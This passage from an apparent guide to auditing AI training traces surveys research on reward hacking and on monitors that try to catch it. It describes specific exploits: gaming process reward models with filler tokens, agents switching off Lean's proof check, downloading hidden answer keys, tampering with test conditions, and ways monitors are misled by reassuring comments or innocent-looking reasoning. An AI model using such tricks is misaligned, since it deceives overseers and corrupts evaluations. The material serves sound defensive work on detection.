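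Critique models also need a definition of an error. Under the instructions in *OPV* (2025), a wrong step is excused if the solution later corrects it, and a solution that tries several approaches passes if one of them is sound. Under the prompt in *Beyond Correctness*, a solution with any invalid step fails. The human annotators in the false-positive study by Wang, Yang and colleagues were allowed to overlook minor errors that didn't affect the answer, which might have included the lost sign in step 4. For fine-tuning data, there is a good case for keeping a trace in which the model notices and corrects its own mistake, because that is a useful habit to learn. It is harder to justify keeping a trace with two broken approaches and one sound one, because the model will train on all three.

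A critique model is the practical choice for the code-writing program because few process reward models cover anything other than maths. *LSR-Ben* (2026) found only two open ones trained exclusively on other kinds of reasoning.

A formal proof checker works differently from both. In Lean, a language for writing machine-checkable proofs, a small program called the kernel confirms that every inference follows from fixed rules. It doesn't learn from labels, and persuasive wording has no effect on it. It would reject step 4, since 2b = a doesn't follow from step 3. But few traces meet the conditions for this check. The problem and the proof must both be written in Lean, and the problem must be translated correctly, because the kernel also accepts a valid proof of a mistranslated problem.

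### How many flawed arguments the checks catch

PRIME contains 2,530 solutions to college-level problems in maths, science and engineering. Eighteen experts judged each answer and whether the derivation supported it. In a separate sample covering 2,500 problems, Wang, Guo and colleagues found that about 17% of the solutions had a correct answer but a flawed derivation.

On the PRIME solutions of this kind, four specialised verifiers caught between 4.7% and 11.9% of the flaws. Such verifiers are designed mainly to compare answers with a reference, so they are unsuited to this task. General models that judged the derivation and the answer separately did better. Qwen3-4B caught 22.1%, Qwen3-8B 29.4%, GPT-OSS-20B 36.8% and GPT-OSS-120B 45.9%.

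These rates might not hold for an ordinary batch. To make the benchmark hard, Wang, Guo and colleagues kept only solutions on which GPT-OSS-120B changed its verdict at least once in eight tries. This pushes the model's own catch rate towards 50% and removes flaws it always catches or always misses. Larger models with explicit reasoning did better on the benchmark as a whole (88.6% for Gemini-2.5-Pro, against 81.6% for GPT-OSS-120B), and newer ones may do better still, but the paper gives no separate figure for how many flaws they catch in solutions with correct answers.

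Even a checker that misses half the flaws can be worth using. Wang, Guo and colleagues trained two Qwen models by reinforcement learning, first rewarding every right answer and then only those whose derivation GPT-OSS-120B also approved. The stricter reward raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 37.1% to 41.7% for the smaller model and from 43.2% to 47.1% for the larger, although the larger model's accuracy on one benchmark fell from 41.3% to 31.6%. Filtering a fixed batch of traces could help less, because reinforcement learning keeps generating new solutions.

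The usual test for process reward models is ProcessBench, a set of maths solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step, if there is one. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explains that it measures how often a model finds that step in flawed solutions and how often it clears sound ones. The headline score is the harmonic mean of these two rates, so models with similar scores can wrongly flag very different numbers of sound traces. A model that scores 80% on both gets about the same headline score as one that scores 70% on flawed solutions and 93% on sound ones. At those rates, the first would wrongly flag 1,080 of the running example's 5,400 sound traces, and the second 378. The benchmark gives no credit for flagging the wrong step of a flawed solution, which is stricter than an audit needs, because the model has still flagged a flawed trace.

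*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a checker for solutions to grade-school maths problems wrongly flagged 18.3% of correct solutions. The checker could detect bad arithmetic but not a wrong plan, so it flagged only 28% and 12% of two groups of failures in which the model had chosen the wrong calculation. The 12% is lower than the share of correct solutions it flagged.

### How process reward models are gamed

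In the first of three attacks on open process reward models from the Skywork and Qwen families, Tiwari and colleagues edited solutions. Rephrasing barely changed the scores, as it should. But removing the question lowered the average score by only 0.20 for Skywork and 0.07 for Qwen. A score that stays almost as high without the question doesn't measure whether the steps answer it. Inserting a false assumption lowered Qwen's score by 0.78 on average, but Skywork's by only 0.15.

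Next they searched for token strings that raise the score of a flawed solution. For the smaller Skywork model, a 100-token string, typically of connecting words such as "Therefore" and formatting marks, raised the average score on eight unseen solutions from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork model's score rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and Qwen's didn't rise.

Finally, they trained a small language model on competition problems with a process reward model as the only reward. When the smaller Skywork model supplied the reward, the reward climbed above 0.8 while accuracy never passed 4%. To find out how much of this was style, they rephrased the trained model's solutions to unseen problems without changing the maths. The average score had risen from 0.246 before training to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, so 43% of the gain came from wording. When Qwen supplied the reward, the trained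 model learned to write only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", which earned a perfect score because it contains no errors.

Qwen resisted the token attack but was vulnerable to a much simpler trick. A good benchmark score doesn't protect a model either. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM was still the strongest model compared on ProcessBench in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026).

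The conditions in this experiment were harsher than in an audit, because the problems were far too hard for the small model and nothing in the reward checked the answer. In an audit, a trace with only an opening sentence would already have failed the selection metric, so it would never reach the auditor. As with hidden tests, the danger is in adding the process reward model to GEPA's metric, because the search can then find prompts that produce whatever style that reward model scores highly.

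### Removing the answer

Rao and colleagues use a check that needs no trained scorer. Their method shows a model its own failed solution along with the right answer and asks for a corrected solution. A model that already knows the answer may invent steps that seem to lead to it, so each corrected solution has to pass a gate:

1. Delete the final answer and keep the reasoning.
2. Give the model the question and this reasoning, and have it produce an answer, choosing the likeliest token each time.
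3. Keep the solution only if the new answer matches the reference.

Removing the gate lowered the average accuracy of the trained Llama-3.1-8B from 22.2% to 21.0%, a modest loss but larger than the half-point spread between repeated runs of the full method. In the experiment with corrupted reference answers, the full method matched a corrupted reference for only 4.9% of the problems. The gate contributed little to this low rate, because making two attempts without it gave 4.3%.

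Rao and colleagues describe the gate as a test of whether the reasoning is the sufficient cause of the answer. That is too strong, because a pass shows only that this model can reach the answer when given the question and the reasoning. It might have reached the answer from the question alone, so the auditor should also run the model without the reasoning and compare. The reasoning may also still contain the answer. The full version of the worked solution states √5 twice before its final line, so a gate that deletes only that line leaves √5 in the text for the model to copy.

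A pass also doesn't show that the steps are valid. The worked solution, an output of this method, contains two mistakes but still reaches √5. Code has the same problem. If the reasoning in a trace includes an instruction to return the stored answer for each test input, a model given that reasoning will reproduce the hack.

The gate is most useful for traces written when the model had access to the answer. Most traces from an optimised prompt are written without that access, unless the search has put answers into the prompt or an agent has found them.

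### Testing whether the reasoning was needed

A model's written reasoning can be sound even if the model reached its answer another way. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Its internal activity combined addition with something like a lookup table for sums of nearby numbers, but when asked, the model described carrying digits, the method taught in school. This mismatch is harmless for fine-tuning, since the model trains on the text, which is correct. A mismatch is more serious when the answer came from a hint or a loophole and the text makes it look like honest work.

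A shortcut probe removes the suspected source of a shortcut and checks whether the answer still passes. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) defines shortcut reasoning as reasoning whose answer passes while a hint or loophole is present and fails once it is removed. If the shortcut is a flaw in the metric, the auditor can score the same output with a sound metric, such as hidden tests. If it is in the input, the auditor has to run the program again. For the code-writing program, the auditor could remove the visible tests from the prompt and check whether the new functions still pass the hidden ones.

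A single rerun without the hint isn't enough to show that a trace took a shortcut. If the program can solve a task 60% of the time without the hint, one rerun will fail 40% of the time even if the original trace didn't take a shortcut. Five reruns in a row would all fail only about 1% of the time. The opposite error, passing a trace that copied the answer, is harder to fix because the program may have copied an answer it could have worked out, and it would then still succeed without the hint.

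Such shortcuts can account for much of a model's apparent skill. According to *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, removing direct associations between a question's subject and its answer cut performance by nearly a factor of three.

*Detection Is Not Enough* uses a probe that changes the question and tests whether the procedure in the trace predicts the new answer. Suppose a problem asks how many pens are in four boxes of six, and the probe changes the six to seven. A trace that multiplied 4 by 6 predicts the new answer, 28, but a trace that reached 24 another way probably doesn't. The probe refuted 81% of the wrong-plan failures, which the checker had mostly missed, but it also refuted 45.5% of correct traces.

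If those rates held for the running example's 6,000 functions, the probe would flag 488 of the 600 bad ones and 2,457 of the 5,400 sound ones. Deleting everything flagged would throw away nearly half the data. The probe would be more useful for choosing which traces to read, since 17% of the flagged traces would be bad, compared with 4% of the rest. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the failures in the experiment had wrong answers, while accepted traces mostly have right ones.

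### What happened on the machine

If the code-writing program becomes an agent that can run commands, edit files and use the internet, its written reasoning is a small part of the process.

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes two agent runs that earned full marks dishonestly. In the first, the agent had to prove a theorem in Lean. It changed a setting in the proof file to switch off the kernel's check, then supplied a term of the wrong type as the proof. The test program rebuilt the project from scratch in a separate environment, as it should, but the submitted file contained the changed setting, so the kernel never checked the proof.

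In the second case, the agent had to work out which records from a telecoms company belonged to the same customer. It found the task's public source repository, downloaded the hidden answer files and converted them into the required format. The submitted file passed ten tests and was correct, so no test of the file could have shown that the agent had copied the answers. Another agent solved the same task honestly from the records and got the same score.

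Zheng and colleagues built BenchShield to catch such runs. Before a run, it reads the task's files and settings and maps every route by which an agent could see hidden answers, alter the tests or influence the score. During the run, it records activity on those routes, using evidence from the machine as well as the agent's transcript. Separate model auditors then judge any questions of meaning. Each run gets one of four verdicts: it was clean, a route existed but the agent didn't use it, the agent used or tried to use a route, or the evidence is inconclusive.

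To study real hacks, Zheng and colleagues had three people label each of 456 runs drawn from more than 31,000 on three public benchmarks. They found hacking in 314 (69%), but the set includes runs in which someone had prompted the agent to hack, so 69% is not an estimate of how common hacking is. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through a run, after a stretch of legitimate work, so an auditor who reads only the start and end of a trace can miss it.

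### What the records catch

The reported 96% accuracy comes from a separate test. Zheng and colleagues chose 60 tasks where the task files alone couldn't show whether an agent had cheated, and tried to create three runs of each: one clean, one honest with a way to cheat left open, and one hacked. They produced 144 of the 180 planned runs.

| Kind of run | Runs | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | Inconclusive |
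| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest, no route open | 34 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, route open | 50 | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Hacked | 60 | 50 | 2 | 8 |

BenchShield gave a conclusive verdict on 126 runs, and 121 of those verdicts (96%) were correct. It detected 83% of the hacks if inconclusive runs count as misses. It wrongly flagged 3 of 84 honest runs as hacked and never labelled a hacked run clean. These runs were easier to tell apart than those in a real batch would be. The clean runs executed a reference solution, the hacked runs replayed known exploits, and the honest agents that had a way to cheat were given guidance on solving the task properly.

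For comparison, a model judged a sample of 40 runs three times each, given only the task, the transcript and the result. (The paper doesn't make clear whether this means 40 runs in total or 40 hacks and 40 honest runs, but the percentages fit only the second.) The model was right 36% of the time. By majority vote, it missed 65% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest runs.

The experiment shows that this model, with these instructions, couldn't identify hacks from transcripts, though other monitors may do better. Zheng and colleagues conclude more broadly that transcripts don't carry enough signal. But a model with no signal would be right about half the time on an even mix, and this one did worse. Either something in the transcripts must have misled it, or it was using a different definition of a hack. The two tests also used different sets of runs, so the gap between 96% and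 36% doesn't measure exactly what the machine records add.

The system's fixed-rule checks take under two minutes per run and call no model. A verdict that uses the model auditors costs $5 to $10, so auditing 6,000 traces this way would cost $30,000 to $60,000. It makes sense to run the fixed-rule checks on every trace and send only unclear or high-risk traces to the model auditors.

Prevention takes even less effort. Running the tests in a separate environment that receives only the declared output files removed between 82% and 95% of the exposed routes in the four categories covering hidden answers, control of the tests, undeclared files and forged scores. Blocking the network closed only about 2% of the routes in any category. No kind of isolation helped when a crash counted as a pass or when the tests were too weak. Both of the hacks described above that earned full marks also got past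 an isolated test environment.

### Records to save

An ordinary trace doesn't show which files the test program read or where the score came from, and nobody can recover these after the machine is gone. The developer therefore has to save them when collecting the traces. This list adapts what BenchShield stores for each run:

| Record | What it can settle |
| --- | --- |
| A fixed copy of the task's files and their permissions | What the agent could read or change |
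| Every command, tool call and file edit, in order | What the agent did, and when |
| Each network address contacted and what came back | Whether answers came from outside |
| The exact files passed to the tests | Whether anything undeclared reached them |
| The tests' version, settings, output and exit status | Whether every check ran, and whether a crash counted as a pass |
| Where the pipeline read the score from | Whether the agent could have written it |
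| Files and logs left over from earlier runs | Whether one run leaked answers to the next |

The file passed to the tests would have exposed the Lean hack, because it contained the setting that disabled the kernel. The network record would have exposed the downloaded answers.

Saving these records lets the developer improve the rules and recheck old traces without rerunning the agent. BenchShield infers network use from the text of the agent's commands, so it can miss a program that opens its own connection. Logging traffic from outside the agent's environment would catch such connections.

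### Judgements of meaning that remain

Some hacks break no rule that a machine can check. In one task, an agent had to write a program that grades maths answers, run a particular language model on some problems, and report the results. The grader it submitted stored the visible examples and, for anything else, searched the calling program's memory for the expected verdict. The agent took the contents of the results file from the answer key instead of the language model's output. Yet every action in the run was a permitted edit to the agent's own workspace.

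In another task, an agent had to plan movements for a walking robot. Its program contained a function that rewrote the robot's physical description file so that the robot's parts weighed almost nothing, which made nearly any movement acceptable. The function changed the file only when the test program ran the submitted code, so the agent never touched the file during its own run.

BenchShield's rules flagged neither run. A model auditor caught both by reading the submitted files and their edit history alongside a statement of what the task was meant to require. To use this check on the code-writing program, the developer would have to write such a statement. For example, "The function must compute its result from its input, for any valid input" would rule out stored answers.

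The developer also has to say which sources are allowed. Downloading a library's documentation and downloading an answer key look much the same in a network log, and a web page that is legitimate evidence in one task may reveal the answer in another.

Auditors need a rule for abandoned attempts too. The agent in the Lean task also tried to tamper with the project's build cache but gave up, and that edit never reached the tests. An auditor can ignore the attempt when judging the score but probably shouldn't when choosing training data, because the model will train on it whether or not it worked.

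## Monitors that look for reward hacking

A monitor is a rule, model or probe that looks for signs of reward hacking, either in a trace or in the model's internal activity as it wrote the trace. BenchShield's model auditors are one example. A monitor should flag functions that game the metric, including working ones that hidden tests would pass, without flagging honest mistakes.

If a function contains an honest mistake, the developer can just delete the trace. But if the function is a hack that returns stored answers, other traces probably use the same trick, and the developer needs to fix the prompt or the metric.

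Monitors differ mainly in their inputs. Some apply fixed rules to code and file changes. Others use a language model, which can review an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. Probes use activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it writes.

### Fixed rules on code and file changes

A rule for the code-writing program might flag any function that hard-codes the visible tests' expected outputs. If the program could edit files, another rule could compare the test file before and after the run.

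Jiang and colleagues tried both approaches in HackTrace, published in October 2026. They collected 173,561 traces from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as it attempted programming-contest problems in up to three turns. The model could edit both the tests and its solution in one setting, but only its solution in the other.

Monitors are scored by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen hack gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean trace. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1. Only traces of the same problem are compared, and the results are then averaged over problems, so a monitor can't do well just by learning which problems tend to lead to hacking.

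Fifteen features describing edits to the test file gave an AUC of 0.988 when the model could edit the tests, but 0.5 when it couldn't, because there were no edits to describe. Seven features of the solution, including the share of visible expected outputs that appear in the code and whether the code reads its input, gave an AUC of 0.983 on solutions that passed read-only tests but 0.614 when the model could edit the tests. A simple statistical model using all 22 features reached 0.985 across both settings and took about a millisecond per trace.

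A monitor with a high AUC can still miss many hacks. With the threshold set to flag 1% of clean traces, the 22 features caught 75% of the hacks.

Rules catch only the tricks that someone has thought of. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) describes a small task in which an agent matches orders to delivery records. The agent can see its score, which is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. It can inflate the score by taking unfinished orders off the list or by marking orders complete without evidence. Two rules, one for each trick, caught all 14 attempts in a set of 60 runs and flagged one of 35 honest failures. The labels used the same two definitions as the rules, so a high catch rate was almost guaranteed. The agent can also raise its score by adding irrelevant orders to the list and completing them, which neither rule covers.

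### Language models that read actions

A language model given a trace and a definition of reward hacking can look for tricks that nobody has listed. The fullest test of this is TRACE, a benchmark that Deshpande and colleagues at Patronus AI published in January 2026. It has 517 coding conversations, 268 with hacks and 249 without, and covers 54 types of hack. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations, under instructions to make the hacks subtle. Three software engineers checked them and rejected about a fifth.

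GPT-5.2 scored 45% when it judged one trace at a time and 63% when it judged several together, the best result of any model. Deshpande and colleagues define this score as macro F1, although they call it a detection rate and describe it in their introduction as the share of hacks that GPT-5.2 found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the catch rate and precision, the share of flagged traces that are bad. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for hacks and for clean traces.

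Very different monitors can therefore get the same score. On the full set of 517 traces, the arithmetic is as follows.

| Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Macro F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 33% |
| 12% | 0% | 45% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 35% | 0% | 63% |
| 63% | 37% | 63% |

On single traces, GPT-5.2 had a macro F1 score below the 50% that a coin toss would get. Its verdicts could still be useful, because a monitor that rarely flags anything but is always right when it does also gets a low score. Claude Opus 4.5 never flagged a clean single trace, but it scored below 37%, which means it caught no more than about 4% of the hacks. An auditor would want to know both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, and the macro F1 score doesn't show either.

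Judging traces in groups lets the monitor compare each trace with ordinary ones. Deshpande and colleagues tried groups of five and ten, and going from single traces to groups of five gave most of the improvement. Models also did better when more of the group was clean. In the running example, nine in ten traces in the accepted batch are sound, which is close to the most favourable mix Deshpande and colleagues tested.

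### Hacks that need context

Some of the hacks in TRACE are mechanical, such as deleting a failing test or storing its answer. To catch others, such as padding code with comments to raise a quality score or finding the solution through a web search, the monitor must understand what the task was for. Deshpande and colleagues report that models did far worse on the second kind, while people did well on both. The comparison favours people somewhat, because human reviewers also decided which traces stayed in the benchmark.

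The evidence for this weakness comes from a different measure, the match rate, which scores how well a model's description of each hack it detected fits the type of hack. Match rates ran from 0.6 to 0.95 on the mechanical types and from 0 to 0.4 on those needing context. So the models were poor at explaining the context-dependent hacks they detected, but the match rate doesn't measure how many they missed.

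Some of the disagreement may also be about what counts as hacking. The monitors' instructions gave mostly mechanical examples, and the models tended to treat badly structured code as poor engineering rather than hacking. More specific instructions didn't change this. For an audit, the label matters less than whether the developer wants the model to learn the habit, so it is worth asking the monitor about poor engineering separately.

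Monitors also cleared hacks for bad reasons. When a user accepted a hacked solution without noticing the problem, monitors often took this as proof that the trace was clean. They made a similar mistake when the agent openly described its shortcut. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that reassuring comments and print statements in the code can also mislead monitors.

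Adding a second model might not help much. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking agreed on 90.9% of verdicts (κ = 0.81), about as often as repeated runs of a single model did (90.1%, κ = 0.80). With catch rates this low, much of that agreement must be on hacks all three missed.

These models date from January 2026 or earlier, so current ones may well score higher. A newer benchmark, HackBench, may be a better test of them. According to *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), HackBench uses real agent runs and requires the monitor to identify the exact commands that carried out the hack.

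### Seeing an action without flagging it

Monitors do better on clear-cut cases. Kezendirane notes that Gabor and colleagues found frontier model judges highly effective on unambiguous contest problems. By contrast, the transcript-only judge tested by Zheng and colleagues did worse than chance.

In Kezendirane's own results, detection varied widely with the model and its instructions. On the same 60 runs, a Llama monitor with 8 billion parameters caught 4 of the 14 attempts under one set of instructions, with no false alarms. Under another set, it caught 13 but also flagged 20 of the 35 honest failures. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a stronger model, caught 9 and flagged one honest failure. These catch rates are rough because there were only 14 attempts to find.

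Gemini didn't flag the trick of adding irrelevant orders in any of the 5 runs in the first test or the 25 in a repeat. It usually described the action correctly, but didn't flag it even when its instructions defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress. The Llama monitor flagged all 25 runs in the repeat and none of 25 honest runs that looked similar. But its explanations described things that hadn't happened, so its success may not carry over to another trick.

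An auditor can use a monitor's accurate descriptions even when its verdicts are wrong. Before giving a verdict, the monitor could list each action that affected the score and explain how. If the same odd action appears in hundreds of traces, a person should look at it, whatever the monitor's verdict.

### Language models that read reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before acting, and that reasoning can reveal a hack before the code does. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training a family of large models, gives several examples. In one, a model had to fix a bug in an old version of pytest, a Python testing tool. It wrote that it would check for a more recent fix, then installed a newer version of pytest and read the answer from the source code.

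Yan and Hewitt, whose flawed coding reward came up earlier, found that reasoning can also look entirely innocent. In October 2026 they reported training three open models by reinforcement learning on three tasks, each with a reward that contradicted the instructions:

- In the writing task, the instructions set a word limit and the reward favoured exceeding it.
- In the judging task, the model had to compare two answers fairly, but the reward favoured whichever one came from Gemini.
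- In the coding task, the instructions asked for correct code and the reward favoured code that failed some of the tests.

A monitor, GPT-5.6-luna, then read the task and the model's reasoning, but not the final output. It flagged only 18% of the hacked outputs on average. In the writing task, models reasoned about staying within the length limit and then wrote up to three times that length. In the judging task, they rarely mentioned which company's model had written an answer. In some of the coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code", so the monitor had nothing to assess.

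A stronger monitor helped only when the reasoning contained evidence of hacking. On coding, GPT-5.6-luna did better than GPT-4.1-mini when the reasoning included a draft of the solution that it could check for errors. On the judging task, it found no more hacks than GPT-4.1-mini.

An auditor can also see the output, which this experiment deliberately withheld from the monitor. A word counter would catch every hack in the writing task. The 18% therefore shows the risk of relying on reasoning alone, and doesn't predict how well a monitor would do with the whole trace. The models had also learned their hacks through changes to their weights, with nothing about the hack in the input, whereas a hack that comes from an optimised prompt starts with text that the model reads.

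### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. One of the probes in HackTrace works in three steps:

1. As Qwen3-8B writes each token of its last turn, the probe takes the activations from two of the model's 36 layers.
2. It multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up, which gives each token a suspicion score.
3. It averages the eight highest scores to give a score for the trace.

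Averaging only the top scores keeps a few suspicious tokens from getting lost among hundreds of ordinary ones. Jiang and colleagues learned the weights from traces of 375 problems and tested the probe on 315 others. A GPT-5.4 judge labelled most of the traces by reading the code, the tests and the results.

This probe reached an AUC of 0.987. Adding two other activation scores and the 22 features of the final files raised it to 0.997, with about 8 milliseconds of extra computation per trace. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the combined monitor caught 99% of the hacks. Qwen3-8B itself, when asked whether the finished files took a shortcut, caught 68% at the same false-alarm rate. It caught nearly all the stored answers but missed most of the test tampering.

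An audit happens after the traces are generated, and the developer may not have saved the activations. Jiang and colleagues also tried running the finished files through Qwen3-8B again and reading the new activations, which gave an AUC of 0.998. This requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell a model only through an online interface generally don't provide. Qwen3-8B had also generated the files itself, so the result doesn't establish that an open model's activations would reveal hacks in another model's traces.

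### Attempted and successful shortcuts

HackTrace has two labels for each trace. The attempt label applies if the final files show stored outputs, special-casing, tampering with the tests or some other way around the evaluation. The success label also requires the solution to pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones.

Training a monitor to detect successful shortcuts can make it bad at detecting attempted ones. Among the training traces with editable tests, 11,003 contained an attempt, but only 294 of those counted as successes. The success label therefore marks the other 10,709 attempts as negative examples. When Jiang and colleagues tested how well monitors trained on this label detected attempts, six of the seven types did worse than chance, with AUCs from 0.13 to 0.33. The same seven types scored between 0.946 and 0.998 when trained on the attempt label.

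The problem is smaller in an audit of accepted traces, because the selection metric has already removed most of the failed attempts. On traces that passed the visible tests, monitors trained on successes ranked hacks about as well as those trained on attempts. But the success label also counts a special-cased solution as negative if it passes the hidden tests, as 150 of the traces with read-only tests did. A developer wouldn't want a model to learn from those either, so attempts are still the better training target.

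### How far the HackTrace result carries

Nearly all the evidence comes from one small model. Jiang and colleagues repeated part of the study with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and again found that training on successes misranks attempts, but they didn't test larger models or deployed agents. Qwen models may also be unusual in how they hack. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes fine-tuning models on 13 types of exploit and testing them on 13 others. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35%. When not asked, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5%.

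The prompts in HackTrace explicitly asked for reward hacking. They told the model to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", and the prompt for read-only tests added that printing the expected outputs would count as success. Partly as a result, the hacks were easy to recognise. In the test traces with read-only tests, 93% of the hacked solutions had a comment naming the shortcut.

Jiang and colleagues checked this by removing the permission to cheat. With read-only tests, the share of hacked traces fell from 22% to 0.9%, or 37 of 4,000. The activation monitors, with their thresholds unchanged, caught 70% to 87% of those 37 and flagged at most 0.4% of the clean traces. With editable tests, removing the permission had little effect on how often the model cheated. The monitors caught 76% to 96% of those hacks and flagged up to 3% of clean traces. These results are still good but well short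 of 99%.

Results on accepted traces alone are also less certain. With read-only tests, the probes remained nearly perfect on solutions that passed. This is encouraging for the code-writing program, which can't edit its tests. With editable tests, only 17 problems had both hacked and clean passes. On those problems, the eight-token probe scored 0.906, barely above the 0.884 from checking whether the test file had changed.

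HackTrace relies on prompts that invite cheating. This makes it closer to this setting than most research on monitors, because an optimised prompt that recommends special-casing the tests also elicits hacking. The similarity holds as long as the optimised prompt states the hack as openly as the study's prompts did. For most other purposes, relying on such prompts is a weakness. Kezendirane cites work by Li and colleagues, who found that monitors trained on hacks elicited by prompts often miss hacks learned through reinforcement learning.

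### Why a detected share is not the true share

Before training MiMo-V2.6, Xiaomi had an agent search the coding environments for leaked solutions and other weaknesses, and fixed what it found until the agent could no longer exploit any of them. During training, Xiaomi regularly audited saved traces offline to find and close new shortcuts.

A separate model grader compared groups of attempts at the same coding task. It could read the repository, the proposed changes and the test results, and run its own tests. An attempt earned no reward if the grader confirmed that it relied on an outside or leaked answer. The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout the run for both models in the family.

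That figure is the share that Xiaomi's checks found. If a check has catch rate c and false-alarm rate f, and it flags a share d of all traces, the true share of hacks is

(d − f) / (c − f).

Suppose the check flags 2% of traces and never raises a false alarm. If it catches 90% of hacks, the true share of hacked traces is 2.2%. If it catches half, the true share is 4%, and if it catches only 18%, the true share is 11%. False alarms lower the estimate, so with a catch rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the true share is about 2%. Xiaomi doesn't report a catch rate, so we can't tell from the 2% how common hacking was.

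The figure also depends on what counts as a hack. Xiaomi's grader removed rewards for relying on leaked answers, but agents can game tests in other ways. In separate audits of models trained without the grader, Xiaomi found a growing number of changes that suppressed errors, relaxed validation or altered settings just for the evaluation. A developer might reasonably count some of these as hacks. The share of hacks may also be higher among accepted traces, because the metric filters out honest failures but not successful hacks.

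As with human readers, auditors can estimate a monitor's catch rate by planting known hacks. These should resemble the hacks that the prompt is likely to cause, since a monitor that reliably catches deleted tests may still miss copied answers. People should also read a random sample of the traces that the monitor cleared, because auditors can plant only hacks they already know.

### Showing the monitor the prompt

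An optimised prompt often contains a written description of the hack, which Xiaomi's auditors did not have. The auditor can give the monitor the trace and the lines that the search added or changed, and ask whether the program followed any of those lines in a way that defeats the task's purpose.

None of these studies gave a monitor an optimised prompt to read, but two results suggest that doing so would help. In scripted runs, Kezendirane's Gemini monitor caught all ten examples of the two tricks named in its instructions, but missed every example of a third trick that they didn't name. When Yan and Hewitt put a description of the flawed reward into a model's input, nearly all of its reasoning mentioned the description. A hack that starts in the prompt is therefore more likely to show in the reasoning than one learned through reinforcement learning.

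Yan and Hewitt then trained new models with such descriptions in the input for half of the attempts, removing the descriptions before each update to the weights. The monitor's average catch rate rose from 18% to 85%, even though the models no longer received the descriptions. False alarms also rose. In the judging task, the monitor flagged some correctly trained models for writing that they should score the two answers equally regardless of quality.

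The auditor can also derive a fixed rule from the prompt. If GEPA has added a line about handling the example inputs separately, the auditor can search every function for those inputs. This search takes almost no compute and doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

The monitor may treat the optimised prompt as permission. The models in TRACE cleared hacks because a user had accepted them, and a monitor could likewise clear a special-cased function because the prompt asked for one. The auditor should therefore write down the task's purpose separately, preferably before the search begins, and tell the monitor to judge against that. The auditor should include the prompt as evidence of what the program might have done, and state clearly that it doesn't define what is acceptable.

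A monitor given a description of one hack may also miss others, including any from a worked example or the model's own tendencies. A second run without the prompt, and with a general definition of reward hacking, may reveal those. The auditor can treat a flag from either run as a reason to look closer.

The auditor should also run the same monitor on traces from the starting prompt, using the same tasks. Suppose it flags 6% of the code-writing program's traces under the starting prompt and 16% under the optimised one. If the monitor's catch rate is 75% and its false-alarm rate is 5% under both prompts, the true share of traces with hacks has risen by 10 / (0.75 − 0.05), or about 14 percentage points. The monitor should have identical instructions in both runs, so it should not be shown the optimised prompt. The calculation also fails if the optimised prompt changes how traces look to the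 monitor, for example by making the program write reassuring comments, so the auditor should measure the catch rate on planted hacks in both styles.

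## Comparing accepted with rejected traces

Monitors can miss a trick that nobody has described to them. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a coding agent that ran `git log`, which lists a project's past changes, and found the correct fix there. Claude Opus 4.6 rated this as routine until the researchers showed it a report describing the exploit.

An auditor can look for unknown tricks by comparing accepted traces with rejected ones. If the metric rewards something the developer didn't intend, the accepted set will contain more of it than the rejected set. The accepted set will also contain more good work, so the comparison only produces a list of differences for a person to check.

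### Three comparisons

The auditor can compare accepted with rejected traces under the optimised prompt to see which features are associated with passing. Comparing accepted traces under the optimised prompt with accepted traces under the starting prompt shows how the search has changed the training data. The auditor can make either comparison within each task and then average the differences over tasks.

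| Comparison | What a difference may reflect |
| --- | --- |
| Accepted against rejected, under one prompt | Hacks, good work or easy tasks |
| Accepted under the optimised prompt against accepted under the starting prompt | Hacks or good habits that the search added, or tasks that only one prompt passes |
| Either of these on the same task | Hacks or good work |

If the model already special-cased tests under the starting prompt, comparing the two prompts may not reveal the behaviour, but comparing accepted with rejected traces still can.

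### Why the task should stay the same

Suppose the code-writing program produces 10,000 traces, half on easy tasks, where 90% pass, and half on hard tasks, where 40% pass. The metric accepts 6,500 and rejects 3,500. Suppose also that the program writes "this is straightforward" in 24.7% of traces on easy tasks and 2.9% on hard ones, whether or not the function passes.

The phrase then appears in 18% of accepted traces and 6% of rejected ones. The whole gap comes from the accepted set having more easy tasks. On any given task, traces with the phrase pass no more often than traces without it, so the gap isn't evidence that the metric rewards the phrase.

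Real data can mislead in the same way. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, analysed 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But on the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs. Harder tasks take more steps and fail more often, so pooling all the tasks makes long runs look bad.

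The same-task comparison also has a confounder, because it compares different agents and better agents may work for longer. An auditor can avoid this by running one program several times on each task.

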